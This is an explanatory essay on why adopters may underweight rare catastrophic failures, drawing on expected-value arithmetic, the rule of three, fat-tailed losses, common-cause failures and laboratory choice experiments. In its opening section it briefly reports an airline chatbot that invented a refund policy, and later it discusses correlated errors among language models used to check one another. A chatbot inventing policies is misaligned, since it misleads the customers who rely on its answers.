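# Underweighting rare catastrophic failures in decisions to adopt technology

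## The claim, and what "underweighting" a rare loss means

Many technologies and financial contracts bring a small benefit on most days and a very large loss on a few. A control system saves fuel every hour until a fault wrecks the plant, and a contract earns its seller a monthly fee until the market collapses. Psychologists, economists and engineers have disagreed for decades about how well people judge these trade-offs. Some argue that people give the rare disaster too little weight when deciding whether to adopt a technology or contract, especially when the system is complex. Others argue that people fear rare disasters too much, and a large body of research supports this view.

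The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* defines adoption as the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads. A bias in individual decisions need not change the speed of diffusion, since laws, insurers and company procedures can hold back a technology that individuals would adopt rashly. The essay argues that artificial intelligence spreads slowly in safety-critical work.

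The claim is that some technologies bring frequent small gains and rare huge losses, that people give those losses too little weight when they decide whether to adopt the technology, and that complexity makes this neglect worse. Any of these three assertions could be true without the others. Insurers already worry that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, fit the first. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes incidents per unit of use that seem to be falling while the largest loss from a single incident seems to be rising, from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy to a growing number of wrongful-death suits. The paper warns that rare severe events could come to dominate the expected loss if nobody makes much effort to control the worst cases. This forecast leaves open whether the buyers of AI agents misjudge the losses.

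### A tool that saves $100 a day

Suppose a firm can buy a tool that saves it $100 each working day. On any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the tool fails in a way that costs the firm $2 million. The expected value of a choice is its average result, which one finds by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding up. For one day with the tool it comes to

$100 − (1/10,000 × $2,000,000) = $100 − $200 = −$100.

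The tool loses $100 a day on average, or $25,000 over a working year of 250 days, but few adopters will have a loss that year. The chance of getting through 250 days without a failure is 0.9999^250, or about 97.5%. Of 1,000 firms that buy the tool, about 975 will end the year $25,000 better off, and about 25 will lose $2 million each. Together, the 1,000 firms will save about $25 million and lose about $50 million.

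The tool carries a good deal of tail risk, the risk of outcomes far from the usual ones, which here means rare and very large losses. A manager who predicts every morning that the tool will not fail that day is right on 99.99% of mornings. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on extreme events, notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that a forecaster can be 99.99% accurate and still go bust, as funds with impeccable records did in 2008 and 2009. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he describes a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. The manager is furious, but the trader sees no contradiction, because a fall, though less likely, might be very large.

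The break-even probability is the chance of failure at which a technology's expected gains equal its expected losses. If *p* is the daily chance of failure, the break-even value of *p* is the daily gain divided by the size of the loss. The tool breaks even when *p* × $2,000,000 = $100, so *p* is 1 in 20,000 per day. The tool's real failure rate is twice that. It would break even if a firm could expect one failure in 80 years, but a firm can expect one in 40, so it loses money. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference, and one year without a failure does little to show which rate is correct.

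The example assumes that the firm can absorb a $2 million loss. A firm that could not should insist on a much lower chance than 1 in 20,000. The example also gives the disaster a single size, but real disasters come in many sizes. Some quantities are fat-tailed, which means that their rare extreme values are large enough to dominate the total or the average. For power laws, a common family of such quantities, Taleb gives the average of all losses above a high threshold as α/(α − 1) times the threshold, where α falls as the tail gets fatter. The average disaster is twice the threshold when α is 2 and 7.7 times the threshold when α is 1.15, the value Taleb uses for illustration.

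If this applies to the tool and $2 million is the smallest disaster instead of the only one, then at α = 1.15 the average disaster costs about $15.3 million and the break-even probability drops to roughly 1 in 153,000 per day. A buyer who puts the daily chance of failure at 1 in 5,000, double the true figure, but assumes a $2 million loss would expect failures to cost $400 a day. The true expected cost is more than $1,500 a day. This illustrates Taleb's point that a person can overestimate the probability of a disaster and still underestimate the expected loss.

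### What complexity adds

A complex system has many interacting parts, whose failures can combine or spread in ways nobody listed in advance. *Introduction to Complex Systems*, from the textbook AI Safety, Ethics, and Society, emphasizes the interaction, which gives the system properties that no single component has. Complexity might lead an adopter to neglect a rare loss in several ways.

The simplest way to underweight a rare loss is to miscalculate its probability. Suppose the tool's 1 in 10,000 risk comes from 100 essential parts, each of which fails on one day in a million. A buyer who hears "one in a million" and adjusts upwards a little will wrongly conclude that the risk is far below the 1 in 20,000 threshold. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman argue in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people do adjust too little, and so underestimate the chance that at least one of many things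 goes wrong. They cite an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most subjects preferred to bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance, than on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was one-tenth red, a 52% chance. Because the two chances are so close, the result shows the direction of the error but very little about its size.

Failures also combine. *How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook and reproduced by Farnam Street, describes catastrophe as the joining of small, apparently innocuous failures, each necessary but none sufficient alone. An inspector who checks the parts one by one may therefore find nothing alarming. But Cook also says that the safeguards in such systems block most chains of failure. Complexity therefore adds defences as well as hazards, and we need failure records to tell whether a complex system fails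 more often than a simple one.

Losses also differ in how they are spread across events. AI Safety, Ethics, and Society's *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. One shark cannot attack very many people, so no single attack accounts for much of the total. Fire passes from tree to tree, so a handful of fires may account for most of the forest that burns. *Envisioning the Improbable* (2019) reports several studies in which people without experience of a setting overwhelmingly failed to tell the two patterns apart and leaned towards assuming thin tails, the shark-attack pattern, even in networked markets. The same error leads people to undervalue investments that might pay off enormously, so it doesn't always favour adoption.

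A direct test of the third assertion would hold the odds of disaster fixed, vary the complexity of the system, and see whether people's choices changed. The marble bets come closest to this, but they are very different from decisions about a power station.

### Four ways a rare loss drops out of a decision

A firm that buys the $100 tool will lose money on average. There are four possible reasons for buying it anyway, and the purchase alone does not show why the firm did.

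The firm may have underestimated the rare loss, meaning that it believes the loss is less likely or smaller than it is. If the firm thinks the tool fails one day in 100,000, it calculates an expected gain of $80 a day, and buying is sensible given that false belief.

Or the firm may have underweighted it. Underweighting a rare loss means choosing as if it were less likely than it is, whatever probability one states. For example, the risk officer correctly writes "1 in 10,000" in the file, but the board decides as it would have if the figure were 1 in 50,000. In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, the Yale economist Barberis describes the standard two-step account behind this distinction, in which a person first judges how likely an event is and then gives it some weight in the decision. Either step can go wrong without the other. Barberis also notes that a person who thinks an event improbable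 enough may leave it out of the decision.

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found that the same people can overestimate the chance of a rare loss and still underweight it when they choose. Their 24 students chose between two buttons a hundred times. One button always lost three points. The other had a 15% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so the average losses were equal. From round 51 the students also estimated the chance of the 20-point loss on the next round. Their average estimate was 27%, although the loss had occurred in only about 16% of the rounds they had seen. At 27%, the risky button would lose an average of 5.4 points a round, against three for the safe one, yet the students pressed the risky button 80% of the time in those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 showed both tendencies. The stakes were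 a few cents, and a 15% chance is far more common than the failures this report concerns, but the result shows that we can't infer people's beliefs from their choices.

The third possibility is an external loss, which falls on someone other than the person who decides and gains. Suppose the firm's contracts cap its liability at $500,000 and its customers bear the other $1.5 million. The firm correctly expects to gain $50 a day, but its customers' expected loss is $150 a day. The tool therefore does more harm than good even though nobody has misjudged anything.

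Finally, the firm may have accepted the loss knowingly. It weighs the right numbers properly and pays $100 a day for something the sum leaves out, such as a place in a new market. Smoking is a familiar case. Barron and Yechiam cite survey work by the economist Kip Viscusi in which Americans put a smoker's chance of lung cancer at 38% on average, when the true figure is between 6% and 13%. The smokers thought the pleasure was worth the risk. Seth Baum, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, calls any choice in which one option promises benefits at the risk of significant harm a downside dilemma. His simplest example is Russian roulette, and a person can face such a dilemma knowing the risk.

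Only underestimation and underweighting are errors of judgement. Better information helps a firm that has underestimated the loss, changing who pays addresses an external loss, and a loss that the firm knowingly accepts may need no remedy. Underweighting is hard to distinguish from knowing acceptance. Barberis calls overestimation a mistake but finds it less clear that overweighting is one, since the weight a person gives to an outcome may be part of what that person wants. The same doubt applies to underweighting. A reasonable test is whether the person would stand by the choice after seeing the calculation, but most evidence about real decisions doesn't include such a test.

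### The case that people fear rare disasters too much

According to Yudkowsky (2008), the pioneering 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people severely overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and severely underestimated that of common ones. People also seem to overweight rare outcomes when they are told the odds. Barberis reports that people typically prefer a 0.001 chance of $5,000 to a certain $5, and also prefer paying $5 to facing a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. This is hard to explain unless they give the unlikely outcome more weight than its probability.

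Strong feeling adds to this. When an outcome frightens people, they can lose sight of how unlikely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named "probability neglect". Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, drew on experiments with electric shocks and arsenic and on public reactions to waste dumps, a pesticide and anthrax. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, see damaging overreaction as the usual result. They say people may pay nearly as much to remove one dreadful risk as to remove another that is 20 times likelier. A buyer like that could not tell the $100 tool from one that fails a twentieth as often, at 1 in 200,000 per day, and would earn $90 a day. Once frightened, such a buyer turns down both tools, while a buyer who has not been frightened may well take both.

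Nuclear power is the usual example of an over-feared technology, and driverless cars are a newer one. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% of American adults would be uncomfortable riding in one. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports about three crashes causing serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, compared with the 58 its benchmark predicts for human drivers. These are the company's own figures, and it concedes that no comparison with human drivers is perfect, but those limitations are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames the slow uptake on drivers' inflated opinion of their own skill. If that is right, the slow uptake reflects an underestimate of the risk of human driving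 as much as an exaggeration of the risk of driverless cars.

Discomfort is weak evidence of overweighting, however. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons are uneasy, but Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that their greatest fear is the loss of jobs. Crash counts also leave out the rare catastrophes that the claim is about, such as a faulty software update that reaches every car on the same morning. Bishop's figures show that 40% of Americans who have ridden in a driverless car are very or extremely comfortable with it, against 5% of those who have not. Bold people may be more likely to ride. If the ride itself reassured them, it gave them almost no evidence of safety, since at Waymo's rate a serious crash happens about once every 90 million miles. Their comfort may be justified, but a safe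 ride would have reassured them just as well in a far more dangerous car.

Taleb rejects much of the survey evidence. He argues that people who give a high figure for deaths from floods or botulism may be including the severity of the event in their answer, because outside the laboratory nobody has reason to separate probability from harm. This weakens the case that people overreact to rare risks, but it doesn't show that they underreact. Barberis offers a more useful explanation of how people can do both. They judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an instance, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Plane crashes fill the news, so people overrate them. Before 2008 few could recall an economy like that of 2005 or 2006 falling into crisis, so people underrated the danger. If he is right, the $100 tool is most dangerous while it is new and nobody has heard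 of a failure, and a single notorious failure could then make people overrate the danger. Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* also treats neglect and hysteria as problems to fight together.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and each can detect only some of the four reasons. Probability theory sets limits on what anyone could have learned from a record without failures. In laboratory experiments, researchers fix the odds and can ask about beliefs as well as choices, so they can separate underestimation from underweighting, though the stakes are small and nobody is harmed. The records of investors who sell protection against market crashes show steady gains followed by sudden, ruinous losses, but an investor who loses other people's money may have judged the odds correctly. Option prices and insurance purchases combine belief and weight in one number. Comparisons of predicted with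 actual failure rates, for things such as reactors and dams, can show that forecasters underestimated the risk, but not why anyone went ahead. Case studies of disasters come closest to showing what people knew and said beforehand, which is needed to recognise a risk that someone accepted knowingly, but investigators choose these cases because a disaster happened.

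## Theory: what a failure-free record can and cannot show

A firm that uses the $100 tool for a year without a failure learns something about its safety, but probability theory limits how much.

### The rule of three

Write *p* for the chance of a failure on any one day. Suppose that *p* never changes and that the days are independent, so that one day's result has no bearing on another's. The chance of *n* days in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the less likely a long clean run becomes, so one can look for the value of *p* at which a clean run of *n* days would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

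(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure, known as the rule of three. Any higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credit it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. They examined well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They wrote that it was premature or even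 irresponsible to call the keyhole operation the method of choice on evidence from a single series.

For the firm with the $100 tool, 250 clean days give an upper bound of 3/250, or 1.2%, on the daily risk of failure. That is 240 times the break-even probability of 1 in 20,000. Ten clean years lower the bound to 1 in 833, still 24 times the break-even probability. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below break-even requires 60,000 clean days, which would take one firm 240 years. The same arithmetic applies to how many miles a driverless car must cover before a clean record is strong evidence of safety.

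Pooling solves the problem in principle, since 240 firms can collect 60,000 days of records in one year. The tool actually fails one day in 10,000, so the pooled firms should expect six failures and have only about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing none. But even a good tool that fails one day in 100,000, and so earns its owner $80 a day, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60,000 days, so requiring a failure-free record would often rule it out.

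The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, but a buyer needs a best estimate to calculate an expected loss. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that people misuse the rule when they put its upper bound into further calculations. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 patients in 10,000, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one had no reactions. The rule allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent, while the observed rate is zero, and neither is a sensible guess. Winkler and colleagues start from the belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and is 95% likely to be less than five times as risky. Updating that belief with the results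 from the 167 patients gives a best estimate of 0.022% and an upper bound of 0.11%.

Using the rule's upper bound as a cautious failure rate can even mislead by making a danger look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder comes out at 1.8% if the upper bound is used as the test's false-alarm rate, and 5.3% if the best estimate is used.

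A buyer of the $100 tool can reason the same way. Suppose that experience with similar tools leads the buyer to expect one failure in 10,000 days, and that the buyer gives this belief the same weight as 10,000 days of observation. One clean year lowers the estimate only to 1 in 10,250. Lowering it to break-even would take 10,000 clean days, or 40 years. That is a sixth of the time required under the rule of three, partly because the buyer starts with some knowledge and partly because a best estimate is an easier standard to meet than 95% confidence.

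### When 240 firms count as one

Pooling works only if the firms' failures are independent. If all 240 firms run the same software and an unusual date or market condition breaks it, they will all fail on the same morning. A clean year at all 240 then provides little more evidence than a clean year at one, and the bound is back near 1.2% a day.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined how much a small doubt about independence matters. They used a target from the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, that a safety system should fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. If the tests are independent, about 46,000 without a failure give 99% confidence that a system meets the target. Salako and Zhao then considered an assessor who sees a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated, so that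 successes cluster, and who always takes the least favourable view the evidence allows. As failure-free tests accumulate, this assessor's confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

The fall occurs because even a good system fails occasionally, so a long enough run without failures makes the assessor suspect that the tests cannot reveal them. The tests may all be too easy, or nobody may notice when the system gets one wrong. If the tests are perfectly correlated, a system that just misses the target has a 99.99% chance of passing all of them, however many there are.

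This is a worst case, and Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the gap narrows considerably once the assessor allows that the software may have no faults. But Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, repeat the warning about small departures from independence, even though their own calculations assume independence. More clean tests won't settle the matter. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor needs other evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations for a clean run. For the $100 tool, that might mean checking whether the firms ran it in different conditions and whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

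### Why past averages usually look too favourable

The rule of three concerns how often disasters happen. A record with no disasters gives no direct information about how large they would be, and even a record with several can mislead about their size.

Suppose the tool's losses follow a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. The chance that a disaster costs more than *x* times the smallest one is then *x*^(−α). At α = 1.1, the average disaster costs 11 times the smallest, and the chance that a disaster costs more than this average is 11^(−1.1), or about 7%. The worst 1% of disasters account for 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of the total cost, or about two thirds.

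If the smallest disaster costs $2 million, the average one costs $22 million, and the tool breaks even at one failure in 220,000 days. Suppose the buyer has records of ten disasters at other firms. There is a 90% chance that none of them belongs to the worst 1%. Such records show an average loss of about $7.6 million, from which the buyer would calculate a break-even point of one failure in 76,000 days. A longer record helps little. With a hundred disasters, there is a 90% chance that the record lacks any from the worst 0.1%, which account for more than half of all losses, and the average in such records is still only about $10.2 million. In the other 10% of cases, the record includes at least one of these extreme losses, and its average is often far too high. Past averages are therefore correct on average, but most buyers will hold a record that understates the expected loss.

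The severity of this problem depends heavily on the exponent. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the number of observations needed to estimate the average of a fat-tailed distribution as precisely as 30 observations estimate the average of a bell curve. The last column below uses its figures for one-sided distributions, and the other columns come from the Pareto formulas.

| Exponent α | Average loss, as a multiple of the smallest | Losses below the average | Share of the total from the worst 1% | Observations needed |
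|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 93% | 66% | over 100 trillion |
| 1.25 | 5 | 87% | 40% | 1.9 million |
| 1.5 | 3 | 81% | 22% | 737 |

Taleb's remedy is to estimate the exponent from the data and calculate the average from that, since the estimated exponent stabilizes with much less data than the observed average. He calls the result the shadow mean. When he and Cirillo did this for deaths in wars, the shadow mean was 3.3 to 3.8 times the average in the historical record. The method depends on the fitted curve holding for events larger than any yet seen, and small errors in the exponent change the calculated average greatly. An exponent of 1.05 makes the average loss 21 times the minimum, and an exponent of 1.2 makes it 6 times.

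Real losses also have a ceiling. If no failure of the tool could cost more than $2 billion, 1,000 times the smallest disaster, the average loss at α = 1.1 would fall from 11 times the minimum to about 6 times. A buyer who can show that such a ceiling exists has a strong reply to Taleb, who accepts risky decisions when the maximum loss is bounded. But a cap on liability doesn't count as such a ceiling, because customers bear the losses above it.

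A buyer who doesn't know the largest possible loss can't use a failure-free record to show that the tail is thin. Taleb points out that one extreme event can prove a tail fat, but no number of ordinary days can prove it thin. Argentina's stock market looked much less risky before 12 August 2019 than it did after that single day's fall. He also doubts that a starting belief of the kind Winkler and colleagues recommend would help, since no statistical method can supply information that nobody has. His doubt carries more weight for new kinds of technology than for drug reactions. Doctors can start from a similar drug and only need to know how often the reaction happens, but buyers may have no comparable case for the worst loss a new kind of technology could cause. Where nobody can estimate an unbounded loss, Taleb advises avoiding the risk altogether, and his argument for precaution grows out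 of this advice.

### How ordinary parts combine into a catastrophe

Buyers who cannot rely on the record may try to inspect the system instead, but complexity makes inspection harder. In *Normal Accidents*, written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argues that two properties make some accidents inevitable. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another outside the normal sequence of operation, whether or not the designers intended it. The other is tight coupling, where the system has no slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can understand it and step in.

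"Normal" here means built into the system, not frequent, as Collins explains in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, adding that many of these accidents baffle everyone involved. One of Perrow's cases is an airliner accident involving a coffee maker. A fire went out and reignited twice. The crew had to land at night, overweight, without landing flaps or reverse thrust. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Installing a coffee maker is simple, and an engineer who assessed it as a kitchen appliance would have found little to worry about.

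A system can fail even when every part works as designed. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about this signal and considered it normal. The software, following its specification, took it to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

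Perrow also argues that extra safeguards can create new kinds of accident because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, adds that these systems always run with several hidden flaws, and that the mixture keeps changing as equipment, staff and procedures change. This also undermines the rule of three, which assumes that *p* stays the same. The 60,000 clean days may come from several versions of the tool, and the current version may have run for only a few weeks. Cook also describes a pattern that closely fits the $100 tool, in which a new technology removes small, frequent failures but introduces rare, much larger ones. People notice the benefits at once, but by the time a large failure happens, so much else has changed that few can trace it to the technology. Cook offers no data for this pattern, but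 it suggests why experience might mislead adopters.

### Two safeguards and one cause

Engineers often protect against rare disasters by adding a backup. Suppose a plant has two safeguards, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 demand in 1,000,000.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards that people had counted as independent, such as a flood that reaches both pumps or a software bug that both controllers share. If 5% of each safeguard's failures have such a shared cause, the chance that both fail together is at least

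5% × 1/1,000 = 1 demand in 20,000.

That is about fifty times the risk if the safeguards failed independently. A third safeguard exposed to the same cause would barely help. It would cut the risk to one in a billion if failures were independent, but the shared cause would still disable all three on one demand in 20,000.

The plant's own log is unlikely to reveal the problem. Over 10,000 demands, each safeguard will fail about ten times, and there is a 60% chance that the two never fail together. In that case, a manager reading the log will see about 20 incidents in which one safeguard failed and the other worked. By the rule of three, 20 incidents are too few to rule out a 15% chance that an incident defeats both safeguards. The true chance is about 1 in 40, but a calculation that assumes the safeguards fail independently gives 1 in 2,000.

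Leveson and colleagues give the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. The joints in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, and the failure of the main seal led to the failure of the backup. The backup also did harm before the launch, because managers believed it would protect the shuttle in the cold even if the main seal failed.

Firms that use one AI model to check another face a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions that had since been resolved. The correlations between their errors ran from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The exact figures are uncertain because some of the answers may have been in the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more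 among larger models and among models from the same company, and concluded that using several models does not fully solve the problem. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The study leaves open whether this holds outside finance. If it does, buying better models could make a second opinion less useful.

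### Whether complexity raises the risk

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford engineer who specialises in risk analysis, rejects the general claim that complexity makes systems more dangerous. In *Managing Failure Risks* (Paté-Cornell, 2020), she gives the example of fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. These aircraft are more complex than classic turbojets but safer. She argues that backups usually make a system both more complex and safer, though they add less safety when their failures are dependent. The fifty-fold error supports both points. Two safeguards that share 5% of their failures fail together far more often than the independent calculation suggests, but still only a twentieth as often as a single safeguard fails. The aircraft comparison is weaker evidence, because newer aircraft differ from older ones in many ways besides their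 controls.

A second reply comes from researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work for long periods with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, among other cases. They credited the good records to habits such as a preoccupation with failure and deference to expertise regardless of rank. On this view, well-run organisations can operate complex systems safely.

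Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow puts airliners and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners have a remarkably low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He puts manufacturing and mining lower, although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates and mining has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have judged some systems complex because they had many accidents, which would make his argument circular. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations because they were safe, so they could not show that the habits they saw caused the safety. Air traffic control is also less tightly coupled than it looks, because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes.

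Aviation is a stronger example of a safe complex system than nuclear weapons, because airlines operate so many flights that their low accident rate is solid evidence. Nuclear weapons had gone a little over 60 years without an accidental detonation when Leveson and colleagues wrote. If each year counts as one independent trial, then by the rule of three the probability of an accidental detonation somewhere in the world could still be as high as 5% a year. Counting each weapon separately gives a much smaller bound per weapon but the same bound for all weapons together. The record is compatible with excellent safeguards, but also with a good deal of luck.

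Leveson and colleagues conclude that risk depends on particular design choices, and that no industry's accidents are inherently normal. This seems the best reading of the evidence. But the claim about adoption depends less on whether complexity raises risk than on whether it makes risk harder to see. A complex system may be safer than the simple one it replaces and still be harder to inspect part by part, more exposed to single causes that defeat several safeguards at once, and quicker to change, so that old records no longer apply. Paté-Cornell, who defends complexity, also warns that when a system has changed, people are tempted to keep using the old statistics because they look more objective.

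### What the arithmetic leaves open

Probability theory predicts that about 78% of firms will have had no failure after ten years with the $100 tool. A firm that judges the tool only by its own record is trusting a small sample, and will probably think the tool safer than it is. Experts seem to make this mistake sometimes, since some keyhole surgeons recommended an operation after far too few cases to support the advice.

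But theory cannot show how people decide. A manager might distrust a short record, or might know the rule of three and ignore it. Another might hear of one failure at a competitor and refuse the tool for good. The arithmetic would be the same even if every buyer were too cautious, so only observing people's choices can show which way they err.

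## Laboratory experiments: risks described and risks experienced

In an experiment, researchers set the odds, so they know which choice has the highest expected value. Most of these experiments use gambles for small sums, and the results depend heavily on how people learn the odds. In a decision from description, people read the outcomes and their probabilities before choosing, as when a patient reads a leaflet about side effects. In a decision from experience, they choose based on outcomes they have seen, without being told the probabilities. People tend to give a rare loss too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn by trying.

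### When people read the odds

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) sets out the best-known account of choices from description. In this account, people multiply how good or bad an outcome feels by a decision weight instead of by its probability. A loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good. The decision weight is below the stated probability over most of the range, but above it when the probability is low. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that overweighting small chances may help explain the appeal of both insurance and gambling, though how people insure against real disasters is a separate question.

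Many later experimenters use a formula for the weight that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed in a revised version of the theory:

w(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

When the probability-weighting parameter γ is 1, people weight outcomes by their probabilities. When γ is below 1, they overweight small probabilities, and when it is above 1, they underweight them. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, estimated γ at 0.78 for people who read the odds of simple gambles. At that value, people give a stated 10% chance a weight of 15%.

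The same curve gives the $100 tool's 1 in 10,000 failure a weight of about 1 in 1,300. The $2 million loss would then count as roughly $1,500 a day against a saving of $100, so a buyer who had read the odds would refuse the tool. The experiments behind the curve mostly used probabilities of about 10% or more, a thousand times the tool's, so the calculation indicates little beyond the direction of the effect.

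### When people learn the odds by trying

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that people seldom have a list of the odds when they decide whether to back up a hard drive or cross a busy street. The researchers compared people who read descriptions of a set of gambles with people who had to learn about the gambles for themselves. The second group saw two buttons on a screen, with no information about the outcomes behind them. Each press drew one outcome at random, at no cost, and people could press as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

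In one problem, people chose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2. It was chosen by 36% of those who read the odds and 72% of those who sampled outcomes instead. Preferences reversed in the same way in the other problems.

| Choice | Rare outcome | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
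|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| Win 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |

People who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, whether it was good or bad. This favours adopting a technology with rare disasters and discourages adopting one with rare large benefits.

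*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled the raw data from experiments of this design, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The description-experience gap is the difference between what people choose after reading the odds and what they choose after sampling. On the simplest measure, people chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome 9.7 percentage points more often after sampling than after reading the odds. On a second measure, which counts how many choices agree with prospect theory, the gap was 13.4 points. The gap appeared in 21 of 33 datasets on the first measure and in 29 of 35 on the second.

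The gap was much larger when people chose between a safe option and a risky one (about 20 points) than when both options were risky (about 7.5 points). A firm deciding whether to buy the $100 tool or carry on as before faces something close to the first kind of choice. Someone who gives up driving for a driverless car swaps one risk for another, so the smaller gap is probably the better guide to that decision.

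The gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer, at least when one option was safe. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report that it averaged 13.3 points across all types of choice when the outcome had a probability of 5% or less.

### How much small samples explain

People in these experiments stopped sampling early, after a median of 20 draws from the two options together, or 14 when one option was safe. In 36% of trials they stopped before seeing every possible outcome, usually missing the rare one. When a loss was possible, they made fewer than two extra draws.

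A small sample is more likely to understate the frequency of a rare event than to overstate it. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 35% chance of seeing no losses, a 39% chance of seeing exactly one, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which would overstate the risk.

People then act on what they have seen. They picked the option with the better sample average 89% of the time when their sample lacked one of the possible outcomes, and 66% of the time when it included them all. People who had read the odds chose the option with the higher expected value only 55% of the time. Someone who takes the gamble after seeing no bad outcomes has usually reasoned soundly from incomplete evidence, so the mistake is underestimating the risk.

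Small samples explain only part of the gap. Experimenters have tried to remove sampling error by making people draw a hundred times, by arranging the draws to match the true odds, or by telling people who read the odds the exact frequencies that a sampler had seen. The gap in those studies ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, with a weighted average of 14.8. Wulff and colleagues also picked out 3,681 trials in which the frequencies people saw came within a tenth of the true ones. They had enough data to examine six problems separately, and a gap remained in five of them. Since most studies in this field offer a safe option, it is natural to compare the 14.8 points with the 20-point gap, which suggests that removing sampling error closes roughly a quarter of it.

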